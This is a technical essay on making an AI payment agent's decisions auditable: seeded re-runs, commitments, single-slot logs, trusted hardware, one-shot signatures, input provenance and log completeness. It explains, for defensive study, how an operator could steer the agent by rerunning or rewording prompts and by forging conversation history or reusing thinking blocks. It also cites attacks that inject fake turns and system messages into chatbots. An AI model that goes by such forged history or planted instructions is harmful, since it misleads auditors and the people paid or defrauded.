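With a fixed seed, an honest repeat after a crash does no harm, because the same inputs should give the same answer. An auditor can also repeat the run, as *DiFR* (2025) does to check a model's output. Small differences in how computers round numbers can still change a close decision, so a dishonest company has a small chance of getting the answer it wants by trying different machines.

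Tool calls give the company more ways to influence the decision. If the agent fetches the supplier's correspondence after the seed is known, the company can keep reordering or trimming the results until the model pays. All the documents should therefore be gathered before step 2. If that isn't possible, the harness needs a new random value after committing to each tool result.

### Where the random value comes from

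One source of R is a joint coin toss. The company commits to a number, the supplier then sends another, and R is the hash of the two. Even a fraudster posing as the supplier can't steer R, because the company's number is still hidden when the fraudster sends theirs. But the company opens its commitment last, so it learns R before the supplier does. If R leads to "hold", the company can claim to have lost the opening and ask for another toss, so the rules must treat a missing opening as "hold".

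The separate opening stage matters because the last party to commit in the coin toss can't see the other numbers, so it can't choose its own to steer the result. *VeriLLM* (2025) describes a network of computers that run a model together. Each posts a commitment to its results, and the hash of all the commitments determines which results the verifiers will check. If the computers post one after another, the last one can compute this hash for many versions of its own commitment and post the version it prefers.

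A public beacon, which publishes a new random number at fixed times, works even when the supplier is offline. The company must use a round fixed in advance, such as the first one after registration. In *Verifiable Random Sampling* (2026), the parties agree on a context that includes the session and the earliest blockchain block they will accept as a source of randomness. Setting only the earliest block would not be enough for a model's seed. If the company could use any later block, it could wait for 22 blocks and choose among their seeds, which would be as good as running the model 22 times.

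The third source is a verifiable random function, which lets the holder of a secret key compute a random-looking value from an input, along with a proof that the value is correct. Only one value per input has a valid proof, so the holder can't choose among several, but it can compute values in advance. If the company held the key, it could test thousands of wordings before registering one. The registrar should therefore hold the key and compute R from the case number and C, but the supplier has to trust the registrar not to tell the company R early.

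### Rewording the input and opening a second case

Once the registrar has recorded C, the company can't reword the input. Before that, it doesn't know R, so it can't search for a wording that happens to give the outcome it wants in the official run. But it can search for a wording that makes the model more likely to pay. It could privately run several versions of the instructions a thousand times each and register the version that pays 90% of the time. The official run would still be a genuine first run with an unpredictable seed.

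To prevent this, the company should commit to one set of instructions for all invoices before they arrive, and give the model each supplier's document unchanged. The company can still test its instructions on typical invoices, but it can't tailor them to a particular invoice. An auditor who opens several cases can check that the instructions match.

The company could also register invoice 1187 again as "1187-B", or ask the supplier to reissue it under a new number. With 22 registrations, its chance of getting at least one "pay" decision returns to 90%. The case number should therefore come from details the company doesn't choose, such as the supplier's tax number and invoice number, written in a canonical form. The supplier can then check the registrar's list for unexpected cases.

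An outside fraudster can use an easier method, sending 22 forged invoices with 22 different numbers. Each is a new case and should get its own random value, so the company needs a payment rule to deal with them, such as holding every invoice that names a bank account it has already refused to pay.

### One slot for each case

Even if the model runs only once, the company can use its key to sign both "hold" and "pay". Rerunning the model would show which answer it gave, but an auditor may not have access to it. The most direct solution is a log that accepts only one decision per case.

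An ordinary append-only log doesn't do this. In Zhang's recorder for personal computers, a single component commits every event and gives it the next sequence number. A "hold" at number 500 and a "pay" at number 730 would both be valid entries, and an auditor would have to search the log to find the conflict.

In a log with one slot per case, the case number determines where the entry goes. For example, the bits of the case number's hash can give a path through a Merkle tree, with 0 meaning left and 1 meaning right. The service that keeps the log fills each slot once and returns an inclusion proof. If the bank and the supplier accept only decisions with such a proof, they don't need to search the rest of the log for a conflicting decision.

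Decisions also change for good reasons. The agent may hold the invoice on Monday and pay it on Thursday, after the supplier has confirmed the new account. The log therefore needs a slot for each stage of a case. The next stage should open only with something outside the company's control, such as the supplier's signed confirmation. Otherwise the company could open a new stage whenever it disliked a decision.

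The supplier has to trust the service not to overwrite a slot or fork the log, although witnesses and anchors reduce this risk. Muraleedharan, Pham and colleagues (2026) object in *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* that any such shared record slows verification and adds parties to trust. The delay would matter little for an invoice due in 30 days.

### Signatures that punish a second use

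Even without a shared log, a signature scheme can deter double signing. People sometimes expect Leslie Lamport's 1979 one-time signatures to do this. To sign a one-bit decision, the company picks two random secrets, s_0 and s_1, and publishes their hashes as its public key. It reveals s_0 to sign "hold" or s_1 to sign "pay". For a longer message, it hashes the message to 256 bits and uses a separate pair of secrets for each bit.

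"One-time" is a warning to the signer, not a limit that the scheme enforces. The company can reveal the other secrets too, and both signatures will verify. Reuse helps other people forge signatures, but one extra signature helps them very little. Two hashes differ in about 128 of their 256 bits, so a forger who has seen two signatures knows both secrets at those positions and one secret at each of the other 128. The forger still needs a new message whose hash matches the signed hashes at all of the other 128 positions, which is infeasible to find. After four signatures, only about 32 positions still have to match, and a graphics card can find such a message in under a minute. A company that signs one "hold" and one "pay" therefore runs little risk of forgery.

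*Double-authentication-preventing signatures* (Poettering and Stebila, 2013) presents a scheme in which each signature covers a subject, here the invoice, and a message, here the decision. If the signer ever signs two different messages for the same subject, anyone who has both signatures can sign in the signer's name.

Their construction uses arithmetic modulo n, where n is the product of two secret primes. A square has two different square roots, ignoring changes of sign, and anyone who knows both can factor n. For example, when n = 21, both 2 and 5 are square roots of 4, because 5 × 5 = 25 leaves remainder 4 when divided by 21. Their difference, 3, is a factor of 21. In outline, the subject's hash fixes the square, and the signer reveals one root for "hold" and the other for "pay". Signing both decisions therefore reveals the secret primes, while signing only one does not. Longer messages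 use one square for each bit.

Poettering and Stebila had certificate authorities in mind. An authority under legal pressure to certify a second key for a website could answer that doing so would expose its own key. For an accounts agent, the strength of the deterrent depends on how valuable the key is. A company that uses a new key for every invoice loses nothing by exposing one, so it should have to use one well-known key for all its decisions, perhaps one that also controls a deposit. Somebody must also see both signatures to recover the key, which may never happen if the supplier and the bank don't compare records.

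Once the punishment makes the key public, the company can disown any embarrassing decision by claiming that somebody else signed it. A company with enough bad decisions on record might expose its key on purpose. Timestamps or anchors from before the exposure prevent such denials, just as they protect old signatures when a signature scheme is broken.

An honest company can also expose its key by accident. Suppose the harness signs "hold", crashes, and then signs "hold" again with a new timestamp. If the timestamp is part of the message, the harness has signed two different messages for one subject. It should save the finished signature and resend it instead of signing again.

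### Trusted memory, counters and rollback

Trusted hardware can stop a company from getting a second decision signed. *Attested Append-Only Memory* (Chun, Maniatis and colleagues, 2007) proposes a small component, A2M, that keeps logs with numbered slots. A program can fill the next slot but cannot change a filled one. When someone asks about slot 12, A2M returns a signed statement containing the slot's contents and the asker's nonce. If the parties have agreed that slot 12 belongs to invoice 1187, the company can obtain such a statement for "hold" or "pay", but not both.

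A2M fills the slots in a log in order. It can skip slots but can't fill them later, so an invoice that takes a week to decide would hold up all the invoices after it. Since A2M can keep several logs, the company could give each invoice its own.

*TrInc* (Levin, Douceur and colleagues, 2009) reduces the component to little more than a counter and a key. The harness sends the device a hash h of the decision and a new value c′ for counter i. If the current value c is not greater than c′, the device moves the counter to c′ and signs

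(I, i, c, c′, h),

where I identifies the device. The counter never goes down, so only one decision can ever be attached to the step from 0 to 1. The company could still attach "hold" to that step and "pay" to the step from 1 to 2, so the supplier should accept only the step from 0 to 1. The company can also create a new counter, which starts at 0 and has a new identity. The supplier therefore has to know in advance which counter belongs to its invoice.

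These guarantees depend on who controls the component. Chun and colleagues compare five ways of running A2M, including as a separate program on the company's own machine. All five protect an honest company if an intruder takes over its main software. Only two of them, a service run by a trusted outsider and tamper-resistant hardware, also work against a dishonest company.

A more common design runs the signing program in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that keeps even the machine's owner from interfering with the program. *TEE Is Not a Healer* (Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman) points out that this protection lasts only while the program is running. Suppose the program keeps an encrypted list of decided invoices on disk. In a rollback attack, the company copies the disk, has the program sign "hold" for invoice 1187, switches off the machine, restores the copy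 and restarts the program. The old list is genuine but doesn't include invoice 1187, so the program will now sign "pay". *ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues) describes a variant in which the attacker starts several copies of the program at once.

The program can detect an old list by storing a hardware counter's value with each saved list and raising the counter at every change. According to *Chimera* (2026), such counters often take tens of milliseconds to read or change and wear out after a limited number of writes. Those limits are tolerable for invoices, but saving the list and raising the counter are separate steps, and either order has a problem. If the program raises the counter first and crashes before saving the list, the stored value will never match the counter again, and the program can't tell the crash from an attack. If it saves the list first, the company can interrupt it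 before the counter rises, make it save several different lists under the same value, and later restore whichever it prefers. TrInc makes recovery easier by keeping its last few signed statements inside the device, so the harness can fetch one it lost in a crash.

Many cloud systems now protect a whole virtual machine instead of one program. According to *CVM-Store* (2026), these systems have no such counter and need an outside party to confirm that their stored data is current. Matetic and colleagues have several processors help one another, while Angel, Basu and colleagues offer an append-only ledger as a cloud service in *Nimble*. *CVM-Store* sends updates to the outside party in batches, and the host can still undo any batch that hasn't been confirmed. A signing program should therefore wait for confirmation before it releases a signature. The company then depends on an outside record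 again, much as it would with a log that has one slot per case.

### One-shot signatures

A one-shot signature scheme would make a second signature impossible without a shared log or trusted hardware. Each key can sign one message, and even the person who created the key can't sign two. The scheme has four parts:

Setup produces a public string crs that everyone uses.

KeyGen(crs) produces a public key pk and a secret key |sk⟩.

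Sign(crs, |sk⟩, m) produces a signature σ on the message m.

Verify(crs, pk, m, σ) accepts or rejects it.

The secret key is a quantum state, and everything else is ordinary data, so only the signer needs a quantum computer. The scheme is secure if no efficient quantum attacker who knows crs can produce a public key and, under that key, valid signatures on two different messages, except with negligible probability. The attacker may generate the public key in any way. A stronger definition also rules out two different signatures on the same message, and *Quantum Key Exchange from Public Quantum Money* (2026) notes that the known constructions meet it.

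No such scheme can exist on ordinary computers, because an ordinary key is a string of bits. The company can copy it and sign "hold" with one copy and "pay" with the other. Software that deletes the key after use doesn't help, because the company can save a copy first. *One-Shot Signatures and Applications* uses this argument to build a test for quantum computers. The verifier asks someone to announce a public key and then sign a randomly chosen message. Anyone who could pass with an ordinary computer could return it to its state before signing and sign a second message under the same key, which would break the scheme.

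No physical process can copy an unknown quantum state, a result known as the no-cloning theorem. Measuring a state also usually changes it, so signing can use up a quantum signing key.

A toy version shows how. Suppose the public key stands for this set of strings:

{001, 010, 100, 111}.

Any member that starts with 0 is a signature on "hold", and any member that starts with 1 is a signature on "pay". The secret key is a superposition, a quantum state that combines all four strings. Measuring it completely would give one string at random and destroy the rest. To sign "pay", the company measures only the first bit. If the result is 1, the state combines only 100 and 111, and measuring the remaining bits gives a valid signature. If the result is 0, the state combines 001 and 010, and the company applies an operation that changes these to 100 and 111 before measuring the remaining bits. In both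 cases, the process produces one signature and destroys the key.

In a real scheme, the set is enormous but contains only a tiny fraction of all strings of its length. Public programs let people check whether a string belongs to the set without revealing how to find another member. KeyGen gets the public key from a measurement with a random result, so running it again gives a different key.

### From the 2020 proposal to a working circuit

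Ryan Amos, Marios Georgiou, Aggelos Kiayias and Mark Zhandry proposed one-shot signatures in 2020. According to Muraleedharan and colleagues, the 2020 paper didn't explicitly construct the special hash function it needed, and its security proof contained a critical flaw. That left no one-shot signature scheme with a valid security proof.

Omri Shmueli and Zhandry constructed a one-shot signature scheme in 2025. Huang and Vaikuntanathan (2025), in *A Simple and Efficient One-Shot Signature Scheme*, describe it as the first construction and explain its two versions. In the first version, the public programs are perfect black boxes, which people can run but learn nothing from except the outputs. Its security proof needs no unproved assumption about hard problems. Nobody can distribute a perfect black box, so the second version scrambles the programs with indistinguishability obfuscation, which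 guarantees that if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs for the same inputs, nobody can tell their scrambled versions apart. This version is secure if such obfuscation can resist quantum attacks and if the learning-with-errors problem is hard even for quantum computers with a great deal of time. That problem is to recover a secret from linear equations with small errors added.

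Shmueli and Zhandry's scheme signs one bit at a time. Its public key is the output of a hash function, and a signature on a bit is an input that starts with that bit and hashes to the public key. Two conflicting signatures would therefore be a collision, meaning two inputs with the same hash. Huang and Vaikuntanathan instead put the message into a string that one of the public programs outputs, as in the toy version, so their scheme can sign a long message at once. Two conflicting signatures would still reveal a collision in Shmueli and Zhandry's hash function, so the new scheme keeps the original protection.

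The size of the secret key falls from about λ^4 qubits to about λ^2, where λ measures the security level and a qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit. At λ = 100, ignoring constant factors, the key shrinks from 100 million qubits to 10,000. *Unclonable Cryptography in Linear Quantum Memory* (2025) reduces the key to a size proportional to λ in the black-box setting. *Uncloneable Cryptography in Linear Quantum Memory* (Huang, Shmueli and colleagues, CRYPTO 2026) combines these two lines of work. It emphasizes key size because quantum states decay, and storing them for long is one of the hardest tasks for a quantum computer. A company that created its key when an invoice arrived would have to keep the state intact until the agent decided.

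Muraleedharan and colleagues, who work at two quantum technology companies, designed explicit circuits and counted the qubits and operations they need. At a security level of λ = 10, signing a one-bit decision takes 2,438 logical qubits, which are error-corrected qubits each made of many physical ones. Creating the key takes about 680 million operations, and signing takes about 760 million if the first measurement gives the wrong bit. At λ = 128, a level cryptographers often aim for, the paper's formulas give more than 550,000 logical qubits.

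These counts leave out obfuscation, without which anyone could read the hidden sets from the programs and forge signatures. The paper calls current obfuscation largely impractical but says newer methods, which scramble only the small secret part of a program, may reduce the overhead. To save space, the circuits also omit a component of Shmueli and Zhandry's design. Without it, an attacker can feed linked quantum states into two runs of KeyGen, get two copies of the secret key for one public key, and sign twice. The paper outlines a fix but doesn't prove that it works, so a secure version would probably need more hardware than the counts suggest.

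This design also requires trusting the third party that picks the secret inside the obfuscated programs during setup, because anyone who learns that secret can make extra signatures.

### One key is not one case

The company can create any number of one-shot keys. It can sign "hold" for invoice 1187 with one key and "pay" with another, without using either key twice. One-shot keys therefore limit the company to one signed decision per case only if somebody has assigned exactly one key to the case before the decision.

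The company can adapt the delegation procedure in Muraleedharan and colleagues' paper for this. It creates a one-shot key and sends the public half, pk, to the registrar, which signs the pair (invoice 1187, pk) with an ordinary quantum-resistant signature scheme. The company then signs its decision with the one-shot key, and the supplier checks both signatures.

The registrar still needs a list of cases to avoid assigning two keys to one invoice, and the supplier must trust it to keep that list honestly. Quantum keys therefore reduce the outside party's role without removing it. The registrar finishes its work before the decision exists, never handles the decision, and doesn't have to be online when the supplier verifies it. Double-authentication-preventing signatures need less preparation, because each signature names its invoice and one long-term key can cover them all, but they only punish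 a second decision rather than prevent it.

Kiayias describes a way to use one-shot keys in a chain. Each key signs a message m and a time t together with the next public key:

σ_1 = Sign(|sk_0⟩, (pk_1, m_1, t_1)).

Each key signs only once, so each entry can have only one successor and the company can't fork its log. Verifiers also check that the times increase, so the company can't later insert an entry between two old ones. But the company chooses the times, so the chain proves the order of the entries but not their dates. The chain could also contain "hold" at entry 500 and "pay" at entry 730 for the same invoice, and the company could show the supplier only the first 600. The parties would have to agree on pk_0 at the start and on a rule for conflicts, such as that the earliest decision on an invoice counts.

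The company can still run the model as many times as it likes before using its one signature. The registrar can address both re-runs and conflicting decisions by recording the one-shot public key together with the input commitment C before releasing the random value R.

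## Proving where the inputs and the conversation history came from

Commitments, anchored logs and single signatures protect the record of a decision, but none of them concerns the origin of the invoice. An auditor might want to establish any of three statements about it:

1. These bytes were in the model's context.
2. These bytes came from the supplier.
3. What the invoice says is true, and the new bank account belongs to the supplier.

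The company's own commitment supports only the statement about the model's context. It fixes the bytes before the decision, though the auditor still has to trust that the harness gave the model the same bytes. Because the company could commit to an invoice it wrote itself, the commitment can't show where the bytes came from, and someone else has to provide that evidence.

### Signatures from the supplier

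The most direct evidence is the supplier's signature on the invoice. The company must have obtained the supplier's public key earlier and by another route, because a forger can enclose their own key with a forged invoice. An outsider then can't forge the supplier's signature on an invoice, and the supplier can't deny an invoice it signed unless it claims that somebody stole its key.

Many mail servers already sign outgoing messages under a standard called DKIM. The signature shows that a server authorised by the sender's domain signed the email, but not who wrote it. An intruder who takes over a supplier's mailbox can therefore send a forged invoice with a valid signature. Domain owners also replace their DKIM keys, so a company that wants to use the signature as evidence later should keep a dated copy of the public key.

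### Receipts from the services an agent calls

Agents also get information from services they call, such as a bank's directory of account holders. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a protocol called Sello, in which each service signs a receipt for every call it receives, using a key that neither the agent nor its operator has. Each receipt records an identifier for the agent, the type of action, hashes of the request and the reply, the time, and whether the call succeeded, failed or was denied.

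If the agent looks up the supplier's new account and the bank replies that the name doesn't match, the receipt records a hash of that reply. If the harness later logs "name matches", the hash of the logged reply will differ from the one in the receipt. This shows that the logged reply is false, but the true reply can't be recovered from the receipt, which doesn't include the reply itself.

Services have to encrypt their receipts because they publish them in a public transparency log. The agent presents an authorisation token with each call, and in Sello this token contains the public encryption key of the agent's owner. The issuer signs the token, so a compromised agent can't substitute another key. The service encrypts the receipt with the owner's key, signs the result and submits it to the log. The owner finds the receipt by searching for the token's hash, then checks the signature and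 decrypts the contents. Outsiders can't read the receipt, but they can see which service issued it and which other receipts belong to the same token. They could therefore count an agent's calls to its bank.

Figuera had in mind an owner whose agent runs on somebody else's machines. In the invoice case the company is both owner and operator, so the supplier can't read the receipts unless the company decrypts them. Figuera suggests also encrypting receipts to a second recipient, such as a regulator, but has not built this. In the invoice case, that recipient could be an arbitrator.

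Receipts take little computing time. On a laptop, creating one took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28, not counting the time to reach a real log. Persuading services to take part is harder. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero and says that services currently have no reason to issue receipts. If the bank refuses to issue one, the owner gets no evidence, and a missing receipt looks the same as a call that never happened.

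A service that colludes with the operator can sign a receipt for an invented call, and the receipt alone won't reveal the fraud. Figuera therefore compares receipts from different services. A real payment may involve several services, so a receipt is suspicious if no other service's receipts support it. The comparison fails if all of them collude. A service can also sign the same event twice. The owner's software treats receipts as duplicates if their main fields match and their times fall within the same second, but the service writes the time itself and could change it. For receipts signed with a stolen key, Figuera relies on the time recorded by the log, which the thief can't backdate.

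Figuera's comparison table lists no signatures by the receiving service for any of seven related systems. However, Figuera also writes that the tool servers in one of them, Signet, sign their responses with their own keys. Sello is therefore distinctive for combining such signatures with encryption to the owner and a public log.

### Proving what a website sent

Suppose the agent confirmed the new account by opening the supplier's customer portal, and the supplier now denies that the portal ever showed that account. The company has a saved copy of the page, but it could have edited the copy. A signature from the portal would be better evidence, but few websites sign their pages. Zhang, Maram and colleagues (2019) add in *DECO* that relying on websites to sign would let them decide which data their users can prove.

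The company can't prove to others what a website sent just by showing them a record of the encrypted connection. Under TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections, the company's browser and the server agree on secret keys at the start of each session. The server attaches a MAC, the keyed checksum described earlier, to everything it sends. The company can trust that the page is genuine because only it and the server have the key, but nobody else can rely on the MAC, since the company could write its own page and compute a valid MAC for it.

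DECO and a similar protocol, TLSNotary, remove this ability by giving part of the key to a second party, here called the notary. The server needs no new software and sees an ordinary connection. In the arithmetic used earlier for Pedersen commitments, the parties set up the connection like this:

1. The server picks a secret s and sends g^s, signed with the key in its certificate.
2. The notary picks a secret b and sends g^b to the company.
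3. The company picks a secret a and sends the server g^a · g^b.
4. The server computes the session secret Z = (g^a · g^b)^s.

The company can compute (g^s)^a and the notary can compute (g^s)^b. Multiplying them gives Z, but neither party can find Z alone. With p = 23, g = 2, s = 3, a = 5 and b = 4, the server sends 8 and receives 6, so Z is 6^3 mod 23, or 9. The company's part is 8^5 mod 23, or 16, and the notary's is 8^4 mod 23, or 2. Their product is 32, which is also 9 mod 23. The real protocols use elliptic curves, where the parties add points instead of multiplying numbers, as TLSNotary's *Key Exchange* explains.

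The company and the notary then derive the session keys with a two-party computation, a procedure that lets them calculate a result together without showing each other their inputs. In one of DECO's modes, the company gets the whole encryption key but only one share of the MAC key:

k_MAC = k_company + k_notary.

The two parties compute the MAC on the company's request together, and the company sends the request to the portal. When the encrypted reply arrives, the company sends the notary a copy. The notary reveals k_notary only after receiving that copy. The company can then check the reply's MAC. It could also forge one, but it has already committed to the reply, so to cheat it would have had to produce a valid MAC before it knew the key. If a connection uses one key for both encryption and the MAC, the parties split that key. According to TLSNotary's *Handshake*, neither party in that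 protocol ever learns the full session key.

The company can reveal part of the page and hide the rest, but the revealed part can be misleading out of context. Zhang and colleagues describe a bank customer who sends customer service a message containing a false balance, opens the page that displays the message, and reveals only the false balance. The company could do the same on the portal by sending the supplier a message that contains the new account number. DECO prevents this by requiring a proof that the revealed text comes from the right field of the reply.

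In DECO's tests over a long-distance connection, the handshake took 2.85 seconds and the request took 2.52 seconds. Proofs for three sample applications took 3 to 13 seconds. That would be slow for browsing but is acceptable for checking a bank account once.

TLSNotary describes its protocol as having no trust assumptions, which is reasonable if the person who needs convincing takes part in the connection. An arbitrator who hears the case three months later has to rely on a notary who took part. TLSNotary's *Introduction* acknowledges that verifiers must trust such a notary, and suggests asking for signed data from several notaries. If the company and the notary collude, together they have the whole key and can fabricate any page. TLSNotary currently supports only TLS 1.2, so it can't be used with a portal that accepts only TLS 1.3.

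Researchers have begun to apply these proofs to agents. *VET Your Agent* (2025) uses them to show what a model provider or tool returned, with an overhead of roughly two to five times. *TessPay* (2026) uses TLSNotary to prove what instruction an agent received and what calls it made to a model and a tool, and releases payment only after checking the proofs. In both cases the proofs cover only the sessions that somebody chose to notarise, so a company could load a page ten times and keep only the proof of the version it preferred.

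### Photographs and other recordings

Some inputs come from a camera or other sensor, such as a photograph of delivered goods attached to the invoice. C2PA is an open standard from an industry coalition for attaching a signed manifest to such files. As Balan and colleagues explain, the manifest contains a hash of the file and records who made it, how, when and from which earlier files. Cameras from several manufacturers already add manifests automatically, and a camera can keep its signing key in a tamper-resistant chip.

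Cropping or resizing a photograph changes its hash, so the camera's signature no longer matches. An agent's harness may shrink a photograph before giving it to the model. The company should keep the original, commit to both versions and record how it converted one into the other, so that an auditor can repeat the conversion. Editing software can sign the new version instead, but the auditor then has to trust that software. C2PA can also use watermarks or fingerprints to match an altered picture with its manifest. A match shows that the two pictures are related, but someone may still have changed an important detail.

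A valid camera signature shows that a particular device took the picture. Somebody could still use that device to photograph a screen showing a fake delivery.

### Words the model never said

The conversation history is often easier to forge than the invoice. The harness usually resends the whole history to the model with each call. Anthropic's *Messages*, the reference for the programming interface (API) to its Claude models, describes this as a stateless conversation. The history includes the model's own earlier replies, which the caller can invent.

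Suppose the company inserts a reply into the conversation history in which the model appears to have confirmed the new account with the supplier. The company then asks whether to pay, and the model answers "pay". The answer is genuine, and an auditor could reproduce it from the logged context, but the model relied on a check that never took place.

Outsiders can sometimes fake the conversation history too. *When AI Meets the Web* (2025) found eight chatbot plugins, used by 8,000 websites, that accepted the conversation history from the visitor's browser without checking it. Visitors could insert messages that the chatbot never wrote, and in seven of the plugins they could also add system messages, which the model treats as instructions from the website's owner. The plugins' administration pages showed no sign of the attacks. An attacker can also hide an invented conversation in a file. *Agent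 Against Agent* (2026) reports that this led one model to treat a harmful action as something it had already approved.

A hash chain over the turns makes later changes detectable. Each hash should cover the turn's author as well as its text:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), author_i, text_i).

As with any hash chain, somebody other than the company must hold or sign the hashes. Ideally, each author would sign the hash of their own turn. The model's provider would sign the model's replies, so the company couldn't produce the provider's signature on a reply it had invented. The company could still go back to an earlier turn, ask again and keep whichever branch it preferred, which is another form of re-run.

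Chaining doesn't detect false material inside a genuine message. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (2026) includes a test in which the user's message contains a fake search result, supposedly from a mathematics journal, stating that 1 + 1 = 1. The message is part of the conversation, so every hash matches. Only evidence from the journal could expose the forgery.

### What the providers' signatures cover

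Anthropic and OpenAI protect one part of the history, the reasoning a model produces before it answers. They hide the full text from callers but may send an encrypted copy, which the caller returns with the next request so the model can continue from it.

Anthropic calls these copies thinking blocks. Each has a "signature" field. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, this field contains the full reasoning in encrypted form and lets the API verify that Claude generated the block. Until recently, the signature didn't tie the reasoning to a particular conversation. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, a cryptographer's blog post from May 2026, reports that both companies' systems rejected altered blocks but accepted unaltered ones in other conversations, and even in other customers' accounts. In one test with an OpenAI model, a number from the original conversation reappeared in a new conversation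 under a different account.

Anthropic has since added a check on newer models. According to its developer guide, Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a block is now valid only with the same system prompt, the same tools and the same earlier messages. If any of these has changed, the API either rejects the request or removes the affected blocks, depending on the settings. The protection covers some parts of a conversation better than others:

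| Part of the conversation | Does a thinking block protect it? |
|---|---|
| The full reasoning in the block | Yes |
| System prompt, tools and messages before the block | Yes, where the new check applies |
| The readable summary of the reasoning | No, according to the tests in May |
| The answer that follows the block | Only if another thinking block comes later |

The last row matters most for the invoice. If the conversation ends after the model reasons and answers "hold", no thinking block covers that answer. The company could change it to "pay" in its log, and the model's thinking block would still be valid. The last entry in a hash chain has the same weakness.

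The company could also delete every block and rewrite the history freely. The API accepts earlier turns without the blocks, according to *Extended thinking with tool use* (Albert, 2025), a guide for Anthropic's developers. An auditor can't treat a missing block as proof of forgery, because Claude sometimes answers simple requests without reasoning first.

An outsider also cannot easily check a block. The blog post's author tested the "signature" field and found no digital signature in it. The blocks appear to use encryption that only the provider can verify, so an auditor has no public key to check them with. The auditor could send the conversation to Anthropic's API and see whether it accepts the block. But blocks from Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 work only in the account that produced them or one linked to it, so the supplier would need the cooperation of the company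 or of Anthropic.

These limits are understandable, because Anthropic designed the check to protect Claude's hidden reasoning, not to support audits. Anthropic explains in a support article, also called *Preserved thinking*, that people were editing conversations to make Claude reveal this reasoning, which they could use to train other models. The check applies to every account using Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies by default only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026.

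OpenAI offers two ways to continue a conversation. If it doesn't store the conversation, it sends the caller encrypted reasoning to return later, which only models in the same family can reuse. OpenAI presents this as a way to continue the reasoning, and an auditor shouldn't treat it as evidence about the surrounding messages. If OpenAI does store the responses, it gives each one an identifier that the caller sends to continue the conversation. The caller then doesn't have to resend the earlier turns and has no opportunity to rewrite them.

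Stored conversations are better evidence of what the model said, but the auditor needs OpenAI to confirm their contents. The auditor also has to follow the identifiers back to the first request, because the company could have included an invented history in it. And the company can continue a conversation from any stored response, so OpenAI's records may contain other branches that the company hasn't disclosed.

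The most useful evidence for an outside auditor would be the provider's ordinary digital signature on the whole request, the answer, the model version and the time. Anyone with the provider's public key could then check every turn. Until providers offer this, a company could notarise its calls to the model, as *VET Your Agent* proposes. Each transcript would contain the history the company sent and the answer it received. If the history includes a reply that appears in no earlier transcript, the auditor has no evidence that the model wrote it.

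### Genuine sources and false or hostile content

All these methods can show that a document came from the supplier, but not that the new account belongs to the supplier. A dishonest employee at the supplier could sign an invoice with their own account number, and an intruder could change the details on the portal before the notary witnesses the page. Version 7 of the payment policy guards against this by requiring separate confirmation, which works best if someone phones a number the company already had on file. The note of that call becomes another input, so the auditor has to check who wrote it.

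A genuine document can contain instructions meant to manipulate the model. The supplier's signature covers hidden text in the invoice as well as the amount, so a signed invoice is no safer for the model to read than an unsigned one. Anthropic advises developers to put untrusted files only in the part of a request reserved for tool results, which labels the text as outside material regardless of who signed it. Proof of origin helps investigators trace where hostile text came from, but it doesn't establish whether the text changed the decision. It also may not identify who wrote the text, because a notarised page from the supplier's portal can include a stranger's comment.

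## Why an unaltered log can still be incomplete

Proof of an input's origin is useful only if the input appears in the record. Suppose the supplier emailed a fraud warning the day before the payment. The agent read it and paid anyway, but the harness never logged the warning. Every entry in the log is exactly as the harness wrote it, so the hash chain, the signatures and the anchors all verify, and an auditor finds nothing wrong.

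A log has integrity if nobody has changed its entries since the harness wrote them. It is complete if it has an entry for every event it is supposed to record. Hash chains, Merkle trees and signatures protect integrity, but they can't establish completeness, because they cover only what the harness wrote. Sequence numbers don't help either, because the harness numbers entries as it writes them, so a skipped event leaves no gap in the numbering.

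An outside anchor reveals when a company deletes entries it has already anchored, such as the records of an embarrassing day in an example from Help Net Security. It can't reveal that the harness never wrote an entry in the first place.

### Two histories with the same log

Zhao proves that this limit applies to any log that only the audited party writes. The proof makes three assumptions:

1. The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records. It may leave out an action, but it never records an action it didn't take.
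2. Independent writers, such as a bank or a mail gateway, accurately record everything that passes through them. The audited party can't alter or forge their records.
3. The auditor's rule for reaching a verdict is sound. It gives "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false. Otherwise it gives "undecidable".

The rule depends only on the records, so two histories that leave the same records must get the same verdict. Suppose that in one history the agent made two payments in March, both to accounts that the suppliers had confirmed. In another history it also made a third payment, to an unconfirmed account, and the harness left that payment out of the log. An auditor who has only the company's log sees the same two entries either way. The only sound verdict is "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong if there was a third payment and "contradicted"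 would be wrong if there wasn't.

No log, however long, can support the claim that every payment complied. If every recorded payment complied, the log would be the same whether or not the harness had omitted an improper one. Anchoring the log doesn't change this, because the outside party receives hashes of only the entries that the company submits.

One proven payment to an unconfirmed account can still disprove the claim, because the claim is then false in every history that fits the records.

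Zhao applies the same reasoning to approvals. If only the company records that a person approved each payment, its records could be the same even if nobody had approved one of the payments. Supporting the claim that a person approved every payment therefore requires independent records of both the payments and the approvals.

### Three verdicts in the email case

The firm in Zhao's teaching example has a policy for external emails with attachments. Each must fall within a grant, a permission that names the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must have approved the grant before the agent sent the email. The claim is that every such email the agent sent in March met this policy. Four emails lead to different findings:

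| Email | What the records show | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Email 19 | The permission server logged a matching approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway delivered the email at 10:02:15 | Complied |
| Email 23 | The gateway delivered it and the agent logged a confirmation in the chat window, but the server's complete log has no grant | Violated the policy |
| Email 31 | The agent's log names no grant, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour | Undecidable |
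| Unlogged email | The gateway delivered it, but the agent's log has no entry and the server has no grant | Undecidable |

Email 19 complied, but this doesn't show that the other March emails did. Email 23 alone contradicts the March claim. Without email 23, the auditor couldn't settle the claim until they had matched every delivery in the gateway's log to a grant. This would also require that the log was complete for March and that no email could bypass the gateway.

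A missing grant doesn't always mean a violation. Somebody may have approved email 31 during the hour for which the firm lost its log. It's also unclear who sent the unlogged email. The agent's log has valid signatures and an unbroken hash chain, but it lists three emails, while the gateway lists four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, or a person may have sent it from the account. The auditor could tell which if the gateway had recorded the program that sent each email.

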